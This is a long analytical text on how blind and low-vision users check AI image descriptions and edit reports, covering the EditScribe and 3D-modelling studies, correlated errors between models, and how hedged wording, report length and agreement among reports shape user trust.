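Users can ask only the questions they think of. A participant in Huh and colleagues' early interviews said, "I don't know what to ask." The 3D-modelling study by Kim and colleagues shows how much trouble this can cause even when every description is accurate.

Their research began with a pilot in which Gene Kim, who is blind and has worked on 3D models with sighted helpers, listened to 12 sighted people describe models and rebuilt each one in clay. Nearly all the describers gave an overview, divided the model into named parts, and then explained how the parts fitted together. They used geometric terms ("rectangular prism"), comparisons with everyday objects and references to the body, and they kept switching viewpoint.

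The researchers turned these descriptions into scripts for the main study. The scripts described each part in several ways, and a sighted researcher checked any additions. The 3D models came from Thingiverse, a website where people share designs for 3D printing. The ten blind and low-vision participants could ask questions while they built their clay copies, but the person reading the script couldn't see the clay and could answer only from the script.

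The scripts were meant to be as good as a description could reasonably get, with every part covered and nothing invented. Even so, when participants had to request a change to a model, as if instructing an AI tool, six of the ten realised they didn't know whether the model already had features that would clash with the change. One participant, whose model was a dragon, said, "Dragons have sharp claws... I think I'll add that to the model." Nobody had told him whether the dragon had claws, and he inferred from this that it had none.

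A description can be good enough for someone to understand or choose a model but not to change it, because an edit may depend on details that never came up. Kim and colleagues call this the use-to-editing gap. They distinguish four ways a description can fail. The last column applies them to Amanda's photo.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could affect Amanda |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description contains something false. | It gives the bow tie as red when it is blue. |
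| Completeness | It leaves out a detail that the user needs. | It doesn't mention that an ear is missing. |
| Expression | It is true, but the user forms the wrong picture from it. | It puts the text on the cat's left, and she thinks of the viewer's left. |
| Navigation | The information is available, but the user never reaches it. | The tool would have told her about the ear if she had asked. |

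A sighted person could find the accuracy and completeness failures by comparing the description with the object. They would probably miss the other two, because the description contains the right information. Finding those requires watching a blind person try to use the description.

Adding more detail isn't a simple solution. All ten participants found the overviews overwhelming, yet nearly all wanted more information. One estimated that he might need three pages of text to learn what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds. Five said it was hard to come up with the right questions. Background knowledge sometimes helped. One participant with a model of the US Supreme Court knew that such buildings usually have inscriptions, so he noticed that the description hadn't mentioned any and said he would ask about them.

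Users may also not realise how much they have missed. Two participants gave their understanding the top rating of 7 for both of their models, but all four of their clay copies got the lowest marks in the study. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusions from the ratings, and they are right to be careful, because one sighted researcher marked all the copies and a poor copy may only reflect a lack of skill with clay. Only two of the ten participants had any experience of 3D modelling. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a user's confidence as evidence that a description was complete.

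The study also differs from using a real AI tool. When the script had no answer, the researcher repeated a relevant passage or declined to answer. An AI tool could look at the model again and might give the missing detail or invent one, as BLIP-2 did with the lollipop.

Kim and colleagues suggest that tools start by describing the part the user wants to change and the parts around it, instead of always giving the same overview. They also want tools to report what they can't determine, so that users don't assume something is absent just because the description leaves it out. Where a 3D model exists as code, a tool can also link its description to the code.

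Ready-made questions are another partial remedy. A GenAssist participant liked that the tool "asks questions that I haven't thought of", and users hardly ever added their own. This saved them work, but they learned mostly what the tool's questions covered. To check an edit, a tool could generate questions from the original photo and apply them to the new one. Going through EditScribe's object list for the cat photo after each edit would reveal a missing bow tie, but would reveal a missing ear only if the list mentioned ears.

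## Whether agreement between reports shows an edit succeeded

After one EditScribe participant removed a bowl from a photo, the change summary and the verdict both confirmed the removal, and the new general description no longer mentioned a bowl. "I think it's correct as I have multiple avenues of confirmation," she told Chang and colleagues. Participants were generally confident in an edit when all the reports matched.

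Comparing reports is also standard advice. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends checking an AI description of a figure against descriptions from other models and against colleagues' assessments. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The reports agree that the edit succeeded.
2. Reports that agree are probably right.
3. So the edit probably succeeded.

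A user can confirm that the reports agree by reading them. Whether their agreement shows that the edit succeeded depends on whether the reports would go wrong for different reasons. If Amanda asks two neighbours separately how many cats are in a photo and both answer "one", they are probably right, because otherwise both must have made the same mistake. If the second neighbour only repeats the first one's answer, Amanda learns nothing new from it.

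### What four agreeing reports are worth

In EditInspector, 85% of edits reflected the instruction. Suppose a tool's edits succeed at that rate, and that a report is positive after 95% of successful edits and 40% of failed ones. The last two rates are invented for illustration.

Out of 1,000 edits, 850 succeed. The report is positive for about 808 of these successes and for 60 of the 150 failures. So about 808 of the roughly 868 positive reports are right, and one positive report raises the probability of success from 85% to about 93%.

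For *n* independent reports that are all positive, the general formula is:

probability of success = 0.85 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.85 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.40ⁿ)

If four reports err independently and all are positive, the probability that the edit succeeded is 99.4%. All four are positive for about 692 of the successful edits but only 4 of the failures, because a failed edit gets four positive reports only when each report is separately wrong. If the four reports always err together, the last three add no information, and the probability stays at 93%.

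Real reports probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 30 of the 150 failures are of a kind that every report gets wrong, and each report is independently wrong about a quarter of the other 120. Each report is still positive for 60 failures.

| How the reports err | Successes with four positive reports | Failures with four positive reports | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 808 | 60 | 93% |
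| Half of the false positives have a shared cause | 692 | 30 | 96% |
| Independently | 692 | 4 | 99.4% |

In the middle row, most of the benefit of having four reports is lost. Adding more reports would hardly help, because they would be wrong about the same 30 failures.

### EditScribe's four reports

GPT-4V wrote all four of EditScribe's reports, but from different inputs, which protects against some errors. For example, the re-descriptions can't just repeat the request or confuse the two pictures.

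All four reports still depend on GPT-4V's reading of the edited picture. If a sliver of white bowl is too hard to make out against a white tablecloth, GPT-4V will probably miss it in all four reports.

The verdict is even less independent, because GPT-4V receives the old and new descriptions before writing it. Those descriptions could sway the verdict, as false praise swayed the judges tested by Huang and colleagues, so a verdict that matches the re-descriptions only weakly confirms them. A match between the verdict and the change summary is slightly stronger evidence, because GPT-4V doesn't receive the summary when it writes the verdict.

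Asking the same model again has a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that GPT-4.1 gave to very hard multiple-choice science questions, with each question asked 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same. The common answer was right for only 52% of those questions, compared with the model's accuracy of 48% over all the questions. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was less consistent. Spotting a bowl is much easier than answering these questions, so the error rates don't carry over, but a model can clearly give the same wrong answer many times.

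Agreement between reports is weakest as evidence about side effects, because reports that all omit the same change don't contradict one another. If an edit removes Elsa's ear and none of the four reports mentions it, Amanda sees no discrepancy to follow up. Comparing reports is more likely to expose invented details, since two models that invent details will often invent different ones.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

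Amanda could instead upload the edited photo to another company's model. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's remaining mistakes.

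A majority vote doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because examiners write tempting wrong answers, while a free description can go wrong in many more ways. But models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, where nobody supplies a tempting option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

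Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models are worth nine votes if *r* is 0, but only one if *r* is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

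Agreement was still useful evidence. The majority answer was right for 72% of sentence pairs overall and for 90.9% of those on which all nine models agreed. But independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the unanimous answers counted as wrong may be reasonable judgements, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the pairs.

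The results for images are similar. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. By a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On the main set, the average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On 2.5% of the questions in that set, the most accurate model was right but the others outvoted it. Most of the models were small and open, so the figures may differ for the leading commercial models.

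*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) may help explain why models err on the same pictures. The researchers measured how much a model's answer depended on the picture, for example by blurring part of it. In the three pairs of models examined most closely, both models were most often wrong when neither relied much on the picture. A plausible explanation is that models then answer based on what such pictures usually contain, and they have learned similar expectations. Cats usually have two ears, so several models might describe Elsa as an ordinary cat.

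### A different model or a better one?

Someone choosing a second model might look for one from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may matter less than accuracy. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

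The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. In tests of 15 open models, using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, *r* averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

In the invented example, each report is positive for 40% of failed edits. Both reports would be positive for about 25% of failures if the two models came from the same family, and for 22% if they came from different families. But if the second model came from the same family and its reports were positive for only 20% of failures, both would be positive for 15%.

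Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in practice from pairing models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. In the models' ordinary yes/no answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

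Committees of models can still work well. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in finding invented details in text by vision-language models about images. Several specially trained models each marked suspect passages, and a majority vote decided the final marks. The entry came first in three of four languages, and the models tended to disagree where human annotators did. This fits the other results, since two or three effective votes are better than one. It also suggests that disagreement between models can be a good way to locate doubtful details, even if agreement is weak evidence that the other details are correct.

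### How people respond to agreement

People tend to treat agreement as evidence even when it isn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of input and could show what each one suggested. The researchers set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether the inputs agreed or conflicted, so agreement gave no information about whether it was right. Participants were still more likely to follow the advice when the inputs agreed.

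Two other experiments also found that people are more influenced by AIs that agree with each other. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when most of the AI agents agreed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on panels of three or five AI advisers when the advisers were unanimous. This sometimes improved their decisions, because the advice was often good. Disagreement made people rely less on the majority but didn't necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

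A tool that shows four matching reports could therefore make a user more confident without giving her much more evidence.

### Showing users where descriptions differ

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, tests whether disagreement between descriptions helps blind users find errors. Fifteen blind or low-vision people who regularly use AI descriptions each examined nine images. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything in the text that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

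The researchers chose images that would be hard to describe, but none of them tested an edit. Three contained things that models handle badly, such as a map full of numbers. Three were poor photos, including one of a medicine bottle, and three called for a subjective judgement, such as whether a shirt matched a pair of trousers.

Each participant saw three images with one description each, three with a list of nine descriptions, and three with an organised comparison of nine. The nine came from running GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each. The organised comparison consisted of a merged description and a summary of where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned. The merged description kept the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass or wood top", and gave the number of responses supporting each.

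| | One description | List of nine | Organised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Flags on matters of opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The counts in each column come from 45 trials, three for each participant. Two researchers sorted the flags and counted a flag as correct if the claim was false or if nobody could verify it from the image.

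Participants flagged nearly five times as many claims with the organised comparison as with one description. They also preferred it, and 11 of the 15 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements as their favourite format. With the plain list, many struggled to remember the earlier descriptions by the time their screen reader reached the later ones.

When participants looked for errors, inconsistency was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the organised comparison. With a single description, the most common reason was a lack of detail.

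Differences between descriptions sometimes misled participants. One image was a map showing how many Americans had ancestors from each European country. Some descriptions mentioned Romania and others didn't, so one participant flagged the claim about Romania, although it was correct. No description covered every number on the map, and the models had included different ones.

The method also can't reveal a mistake that all nine descriptions share. The organised comparison would list such a mistake under "agreements", where users are least likely to question it. One participant felt "pretty secure" about the claims listed there.

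### Discernment or general suspicion?

Users would flag more claims and give lower reliability ratings whether they had become more discerning or just more suspicious, so neither result can distinguish the two. A more discerning user flags more of the false claims and leaves the true ones alone, while a more suspicious user flags more of both.

The counts of correct and false flags are more informative. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 78% of flags were correct with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the organised comparison. This slight rise is some evidence that participants became more discerning. If they had only become more suspicious and flagged extra claims at random, the share should have fallen, unless most of the claims were unreliable.

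This evidence is limited because the participants judged different text in each condition, and nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. The number of correct flags rose less than fourfold between one description and the list of nine. The number of different mistakes probably rose less than ninefold, since many would have appeared in several descriptions, but participants may still have found a smaller share of them.

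The study also omits the total numbers of reliable and unreliable claims, giving only the number of each that participants flagged. Without those totals, we can't calculate the share of each kind that participants flagged, and measuring discernment requires both shares. Suppose a text has 10 unreliable claims and 40 reliable ones. Someone who flags 8 of the unreliable claims and 2 of the reliable ones is discerning, while someone who flags 8 of the unreliable claims and 32 of the reliable ones is suspicious of most claims.

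The fall in perceived reliability was probably appropriate for these images, since the descriptions contained many errors. But users should also keep trusting descriptions that are accurate, and the study had no easy images to test whether they do. Models vary their wording even when they are all correct, so a list of differences might make users doubt an accurate description. A follow-up study could test this by mixing easy and hard images and having all participants judge the same claims, with or without the other descriptions.

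### When reports disagree

In the invented example with four independent reports, one negative report leaves the probability of success at about 86%, almost the same as before the user read any of them. Two negative reports lower it to about 18%. But counting reports this way makes sense only if they are independent and equally reliable. If three share a cause of error, the fourth may be more credible, so checking what information each report was based on is better than counting them.

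The EditScribe participant with "multiple avenues of confirmation" received conflicting reports about a blurred woman. The change summary described the woman as removed, while the judgment was only that the woman couldn't be identified. The participant asked whether there was a blurred image of a human in the background, and the answer was yes. The participant concluded that "the summary was wrong, and the judgment was correct".

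She was probably right, but the answer to her question was weak evidence because it came from GPT-4V, which had written both of the conflicting reports. Her wording also suggested a blurred figure, so "What is in the background?" would have been a better test.

A stronger reason to believe the verdict is that she had asked for a blur, and EditScribe's blur operation softens an object without deleting it. The mismatch might also arise because GPT-4V had different inputs for the two reports. It had the instruction when it wrote the verdict, so it could recognise an indistinct shape as a blurred woman. When it wrote the summary, it had only the two pictures and may have mistaken the same shape for background.

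Users can also test for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and users can notice this without knowing the right answer. Amanda could ask "Is there an orange cat in this picture?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is this picture free of orange cats?" If the answer to both is yes, at least one answer is wrong.

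This check catches only some errors. A model that misses the cat may consistently answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. In the yes/no answers that Gorbett and colleagues studied, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The remaining errors produced consistent answers, as correct answers would. If GPT-4V had described the blurred woman as removed in both reports, the participant would have had no mismatch to ask about.

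## How the form of a report affects trust

The same model, comparing the same two pictures, could report either "the edit is successful" or "the edit appears to be successful." Amanda can't tell whether "appears to be" reflects a real doubt or the model's usual style, but the wording may still determine whether she posts the photo.

The wording and length of a report can change how much people trust it and how well they can tell right reports from wrong ones. The second effect matters more to Amanda, and a design can have either effect without the other.

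### What ten users thought of EditScribe's reports

Chang and colleagues tested EditScribe with ten people over Zoom. Eight were totally blind, one had some light perception and one had low vision. The study had five sessions and took each person about two hours. After a tutorial, participants made five separate edits and then made the missing-cat flyer. Next, they made a flyer seeking someone to build a bathroom shelf, for which they had to choose their own edits to a cluttered photo of a sink. In the last session, five of them edited their own photos.

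After each of the five edits, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident that the edit is successful" from 1 to 7.

| Edit | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Changing the colour of a wall | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Removing a bowl | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Blurring a person | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Brightening a dog | 5.3 | 1.1 |

With only ten people, a gap of a few tenths means little, but the gap between text and brightness is probably real. Confidence was highest where the four reports were simple and consistent. Some of the doubt came from not understanding the edits rather than from the reports. One man said, "I'm not sure what is supposed to happen when I make something brighter", and another didn't know what blurring was meant to do. Even an accurate report may not convince someone who doesn't know what a successful edit looks like.

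The study's main text gives no error rate for the reports, so these scores measure trust but can't show whether that trust was justified. Participants also kept working on each edit until they were satisfied it was done, which probably raised the scores.

None of the four reports was a clear favourite. Participants found that the change summary gave too little information on its own, so they tended to compare it with the verdict. They liked the general description because it gave them a "new mental image" of the photo. The object list helped them name things in later requests, but it became confusing for the cluttered sink. The list was full of guesses such as "possibly for" and "likely filled with", and the photographer in the group thought it included more objects than there were.

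Participants' average confidence was close to 6 out of 7, but most wanted a sighted person to look at a picture before they posted it. One woman said, "You have to put a lot of faith in the technology you use," and pointed out that if someone told her the sky was green, she would have no way to disprove it.

### Confident and hedged wording

EditScribe's tone affected some participants. One man read that an edit "appears to be successful" and asked, "so is this successful or not?" Another was willing to give a verdict some credit "based purely on that confident, sounding language". The study doesn't show whether GPT-4V's confident verdicts were right more often than its hesitant ones.

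A larger experiment shows that tone can change trust even when it carries no information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the answers themselves, so their position was somewhat like Amanda's.

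For 179 of the participants, the answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers spread these openings evenly across the questions, so each question appeared with every opening. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording for all three models and both kinds of question.

The researchers then examined whether wording could also help people detect errors. They measured the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer, and kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match it, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. They scored these ratings in two ways:

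calibration error = the sum, over groups of answers with similar confidence, of (share of all answers in the group) × (gap between average confidence and share correct)

discrimination = the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the person was more confident in the right one

Suppose someone estimates how likely each of 40 answers is to be right. She gives 30 of them a 90% chance, but only 18 (60%) are right. She gives the other ten a 50% chance, and five are right. Her calibration error is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 0, or 22.5 percentage points. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

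When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored only about 0.6 on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so the models had useful information that their wording didn't convey. Matching the wording to the internal confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. The gain in discrimination matters more, because a developer could reduce overconfidence by hedging every answer, which wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones.

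This was a simulation, since no participant used a tool whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The matched wording helped participants judge which of the model's answers were likely to be right, but the answers they then gave to the exam questions were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Amanda might benefit more, because she can undo a doubtful edit or ask a neighbour to look at it.

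An editing tool would also need an internal confidence that tracks whether the edit worked. When the model reports an action, its confidence may only reflect how plausible the sentence is.

People can also ignore hedges altogether. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), six blind people read 14 tweets with automatic picture captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about errors and explained the hedges. One tweet, from Hillary Clinton, was about people who may think "our best days are behind us". The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made the caption fit the tweet by suggesting that the skateboarder was an older man, instead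 of doubting the caption.

The two studies' results may differ because Steyvers and colleagues asked people for a probability after every answer, which kept them thinking about reliability, while the Twitter users were trying to make sense of a tweet. Someone checking an edit is looking for mistakes, so she would probably pay more attention to a hedge than the Twitter users did, though perhaps not if every report contained one.

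### Emphasising the chance of being wrong

MacLeod and colleagues followed their observations with an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each read ten tweets with captions in one of four styles. The openings below, for a caption about a cat on a kitchen counter, all express the same level of confidence.

| | Chance of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
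| In words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |
| As a number | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |

The style made no significant difference to overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, trust averaged 1.8 on a three-point scale if the caption emphasised the chance of error, compared with 2.0 for the positive style, and participants also found it less helpful for understanding the picture. When a caption fitted its tweet, trust was the same in both styles, but participants found the caption slightly more helpful if it emphasised the chance of error.

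The negative style made people more sceptical of the four badly fitting captions, which was warranted because all four were at least partly wrong. The effect was small, though, and the experiment measured trust and helpfulness without asking participants to pick out the wrong captions.

The positive and negative wordings also weren't always equally strong. For the least certain captions, the positive wording was "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative wording was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", which is a much clearer warning regardless of framing. This difference in strength probably isn't the whole explanation, because captions with words and captions with numbers produced similar results overall.

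Negative framing may help less with edits than with tweets, because a false report of success fits the user's expectations. Amanda asked the tool to remove the orange cat, so the claim in "There's a small chance I'm wrong, but I think the orange cat is gone" matches what she expects. The same framing might work better on an odd claim, such as EditScribe's report of an added penguin.

Stated probabilities had little effect on trust in this experiment. Average trust was 2.0 for captions that expressed high confidence and 1.96 for those that expressed low confidence, combining captions that used words with those that used numbers. Participants were probably right not to give the stated probabilities much weight. One tweet about an alligator interrupting a round of golf had a photo of the animal crossing the course, and the caption gave a 98% chance that the photo showed a horse in a green field.

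A probability is useful only if events the tool rates as 98% likely happen about 98% of the time. Before showing users such figures, a developer could test them on edits with known results by measuring calibration error, as Steyvers and colleagues did for people.

### Length and detail

A longer report might contain more clues that something is wrong, but it can also just seem more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment varied the length of the explanations as well as the tone. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. A third version, of about nine words, contained only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

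Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version.

The explanations could have helped readers who knew enough to spot a flaw in them, but most participants didn't. A blind user may also be unable to spot a flaw in a detailed account of how the light falls on a repaired floor, so a long EditScribe verdict could earn trust for the same poor reason. However, the explanations in the experiment argued for a single answer, whereas a longer report on an edit can describe more of the picture. The extra length helps the user if it includes something she knows to be false.

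The kind of detail in a report matters too. *VizXpress* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 blind people an image editor with GPT-4o feedback on things like framing, style, colour and lighting. Eleven found the feedback too abstract for fine editing decisions, and it didn't help them enough in verifying subtle changes to colour and light. Similarly, EditScribe's users were least confident about brightness. VizXpress participants particularly valued before-and-after comparisons, which show how much an edit has changed the picture as well as what it looks like now.

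Six of the 14 also worried that the feedback was too positive and might hide an honest opinion of their pictures. Users who think a tool praises everything may stop trusting it even when the praise is fair.

Other formats have increased scepticism. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites earlier research on ImageExplorer, a tool that lets people explore the parts of a picture by touch. Using it made blind participants more sceptical of incorrect AI output than reading a caption did. *Surfacing Variations* reports a similar result from giving participants several descriptions of the same picture.

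### How many errors blind users catch

To measure directly how well users detect errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong and ask users to find them. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) did this with a phone app that identified groceries. Twelve blind and low-vision people each received 15 items at home, including regular and diet cola, two flavours of sparkling water, and chicken broth. They photographed each item twice, for 30 trials each, and judged whether the app had named it correctly.

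The app was right 76% of the time. Participants accepted about 96% of the correct labels but noticed only about half of the wrong ones. By these averages, an accepted label was right about 86% of the time, so their checking helped. Some people caught most of the errors and others very few.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a label was correct. They were certain or very certain in 90% of trials when they accepted a correct label and in 84% when they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the twelve participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify, although the group had missed about half of the errors.

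Participants were no better at finding errors in a second round with the same groceries. They found 51% of the errors the first time and 46% the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second round they decided in about 4 seconds instead of 7 and felt less certain. One woman said the app had given her different information the second time, so she no longer knew whether to trust it.

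The app returned "Don't know" instead of naming an item if its confidence was below 40% or its guesses were too scattered. Participants then usually turned the item around and took another photo. Even with the least certain answers withheld, about a quarter of the labels the app gave were wrong.

The test was difficult in some ways because several items felt nearly identical, but participants knew the full list of items and could hold each one. One man could tell that a can had been misidentified as tomatoes because broth moves more like a liquid. Amanda can't check her edited photo by touch, so she may well miss more than half of the false reports on her edits. But an editing tool gives her more text than a single label, and she can ask follow-up questions.

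### How users decide what to check

Most people don't check every output. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about apps they used regularly. In nine of the 20 cases, each a participant using one app, the participant never verified the results. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one man said. Some others thought they would notice errors anyway. Yet in 16 of the 20 cases, participants agreed that they cared about errors. One woman who used an app called Seeing AI said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," which is a good reason to doubt any estimate of how often errors occur.

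People also don't always check the way they say they do. The woman who imagined an older skateboarder told MacLeod and colleagues that she trusted the captions only 50% and wouldn't share a photo until her daughter had looked at it. But she admitted she would probably have retweeted Clinton's photo "thinking it was a photo of a skateboarder".

Trust depends heavily on the stakes. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people who use generative AI. The interviewees were happy to use it for drafting emails but preferred a person for financial, medical and navigation-critical information. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%."

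This policy is sensible, but Dey and colleagues point out that it requires users to know in advance which tasks will matter. Removing a cat from a photo seems minor, but it matters if the edit also changes a digit of Amanda's phone number.

Prior knowledge makes an AI tool's report much easier to check. In *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people kept diaries of their use of Be My AI for ten days. When the app gave an expiry date of February 2024 for a bag of salad, one participant "knew it couldn't be that old". But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were hard for them to verify.

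Dey and colleagues found the same pattern and concluded that people often turn to AI because they don't know something, which is also when they are least able to catch a mistake. Editing makes this worse because it creates facts that the user couldn't have known. Amanda knows her own phone number and that Elsa is white, but she has no prior knowledge of what the tool painted where Rosa used to sit.

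Experience with AI tools can raise or lower users' trust. Half of EditScribe's participants were wary because they had seen AI make mistakes, while those most familiar with AI tended to trust its reports more. One participant in *Say It My Way*, who was new to this kind of app, trusted it from the start because she was getting good results. A participant in Dey and colleagues' study had become less careful over time, though more about privacy than accuracy, because "convenience kind of wins". These findings don't show that experienced users are better at finding errors.

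When something goes wrong, users may blame themselves. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often blamed minor errors on their own camera angle or lighting. An EditScribe participant who tried to remove the lid of a bowl from his own photo thought his instruction was too complicated. He shortened it twice, finally asking only to "remove the lid in the image". The problem seems to have been that EditScribe hadn't recognised the lid as an object. A report that included this would have spared him the retries and given him a more accurate idea of what the tool could do.

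### What checking costs

Some participants found EditScribe's four reports excessive. One man said, "There might be a point where they become redundant", though he appreciated having them all for now. A data analyst who used AI every day saw "no need for so many levels of checks" and thought most people would be fine with a short description of the change and a statement that it had succeeded.

Yet the same analyst had compared the change summary with the verdict and so caught the false report that a woman had been removed. With the short version she recommended, she might have believed it.

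Extra reports can also help users decide when to look more closely. The photographer compared the summary with the verdict after his edits and was more likely to ask follow-up questions when the two didn't match. This was efficient because he spent the most time on the edits that seemed most doubtful.

The main drawback is the time it takes to listen. In the *Say It My Way* diaries, the app's side of a conversation had a median length of 160 words, which takes about half a minute to hear at 300 words a minute. Four reports of that length would take about two minutes after every edit, whereas a sighted person can glance at the picture.

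A user might reasonably skip this check, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 15% of edits fail, as in EditInspector, that the tool always reports success, and that a two-minute check catches half of the failures. The user would catch one failure in about every 13 checks, or one for about every 27 minutes of listening. That is probably worthwhile for a poster with her phone number on it but not for a joke sent to a friend. If only 2% of edits failed, catching one failure would take 100 checks, or more than three hours. As tools improve, users therefore have less reason to check, and the remaining errors become more likely to go unnoticed.

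Asking another person has drawbacks too. The woman who checked photos with her daughter before retweeting them said her daughter was losing patience with the requests. Participants in Dey and colleagues' study liked AI partly because it spared their families and friends such routine questions.

A tool can also offer a way to check its report that some users can't practically use. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) presents a prototype that answers questions about technical documents and cites the parts it used for each answer. The paper acknowledges that these references don't make an answer correct, and that a blind reader may find it impractical to check one by opening a data record or returning to the original PDF. An editing tool that linked each claim to a region of the picture would have the same weakness.

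Developers may have little incentive to encourage users to check reports. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of a touch-and-sound map, cites earlier research in which sighted crowdworkers used several designs for AI advice. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice even when it is wrong. A company that chose its report format by user satisfaction could easily end up with short, confident reports that users like and seldom question.

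Participants in several studies suggested letting users control the amount of detail. Some in *Say It My Way* wanted an overview first and more detail on request. One proposed a "hurry button" for when he only needed to hear that his clothes had no stain. Dey and colleagues recommend a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation tasks that would emphasize the tool's uncertainty more.

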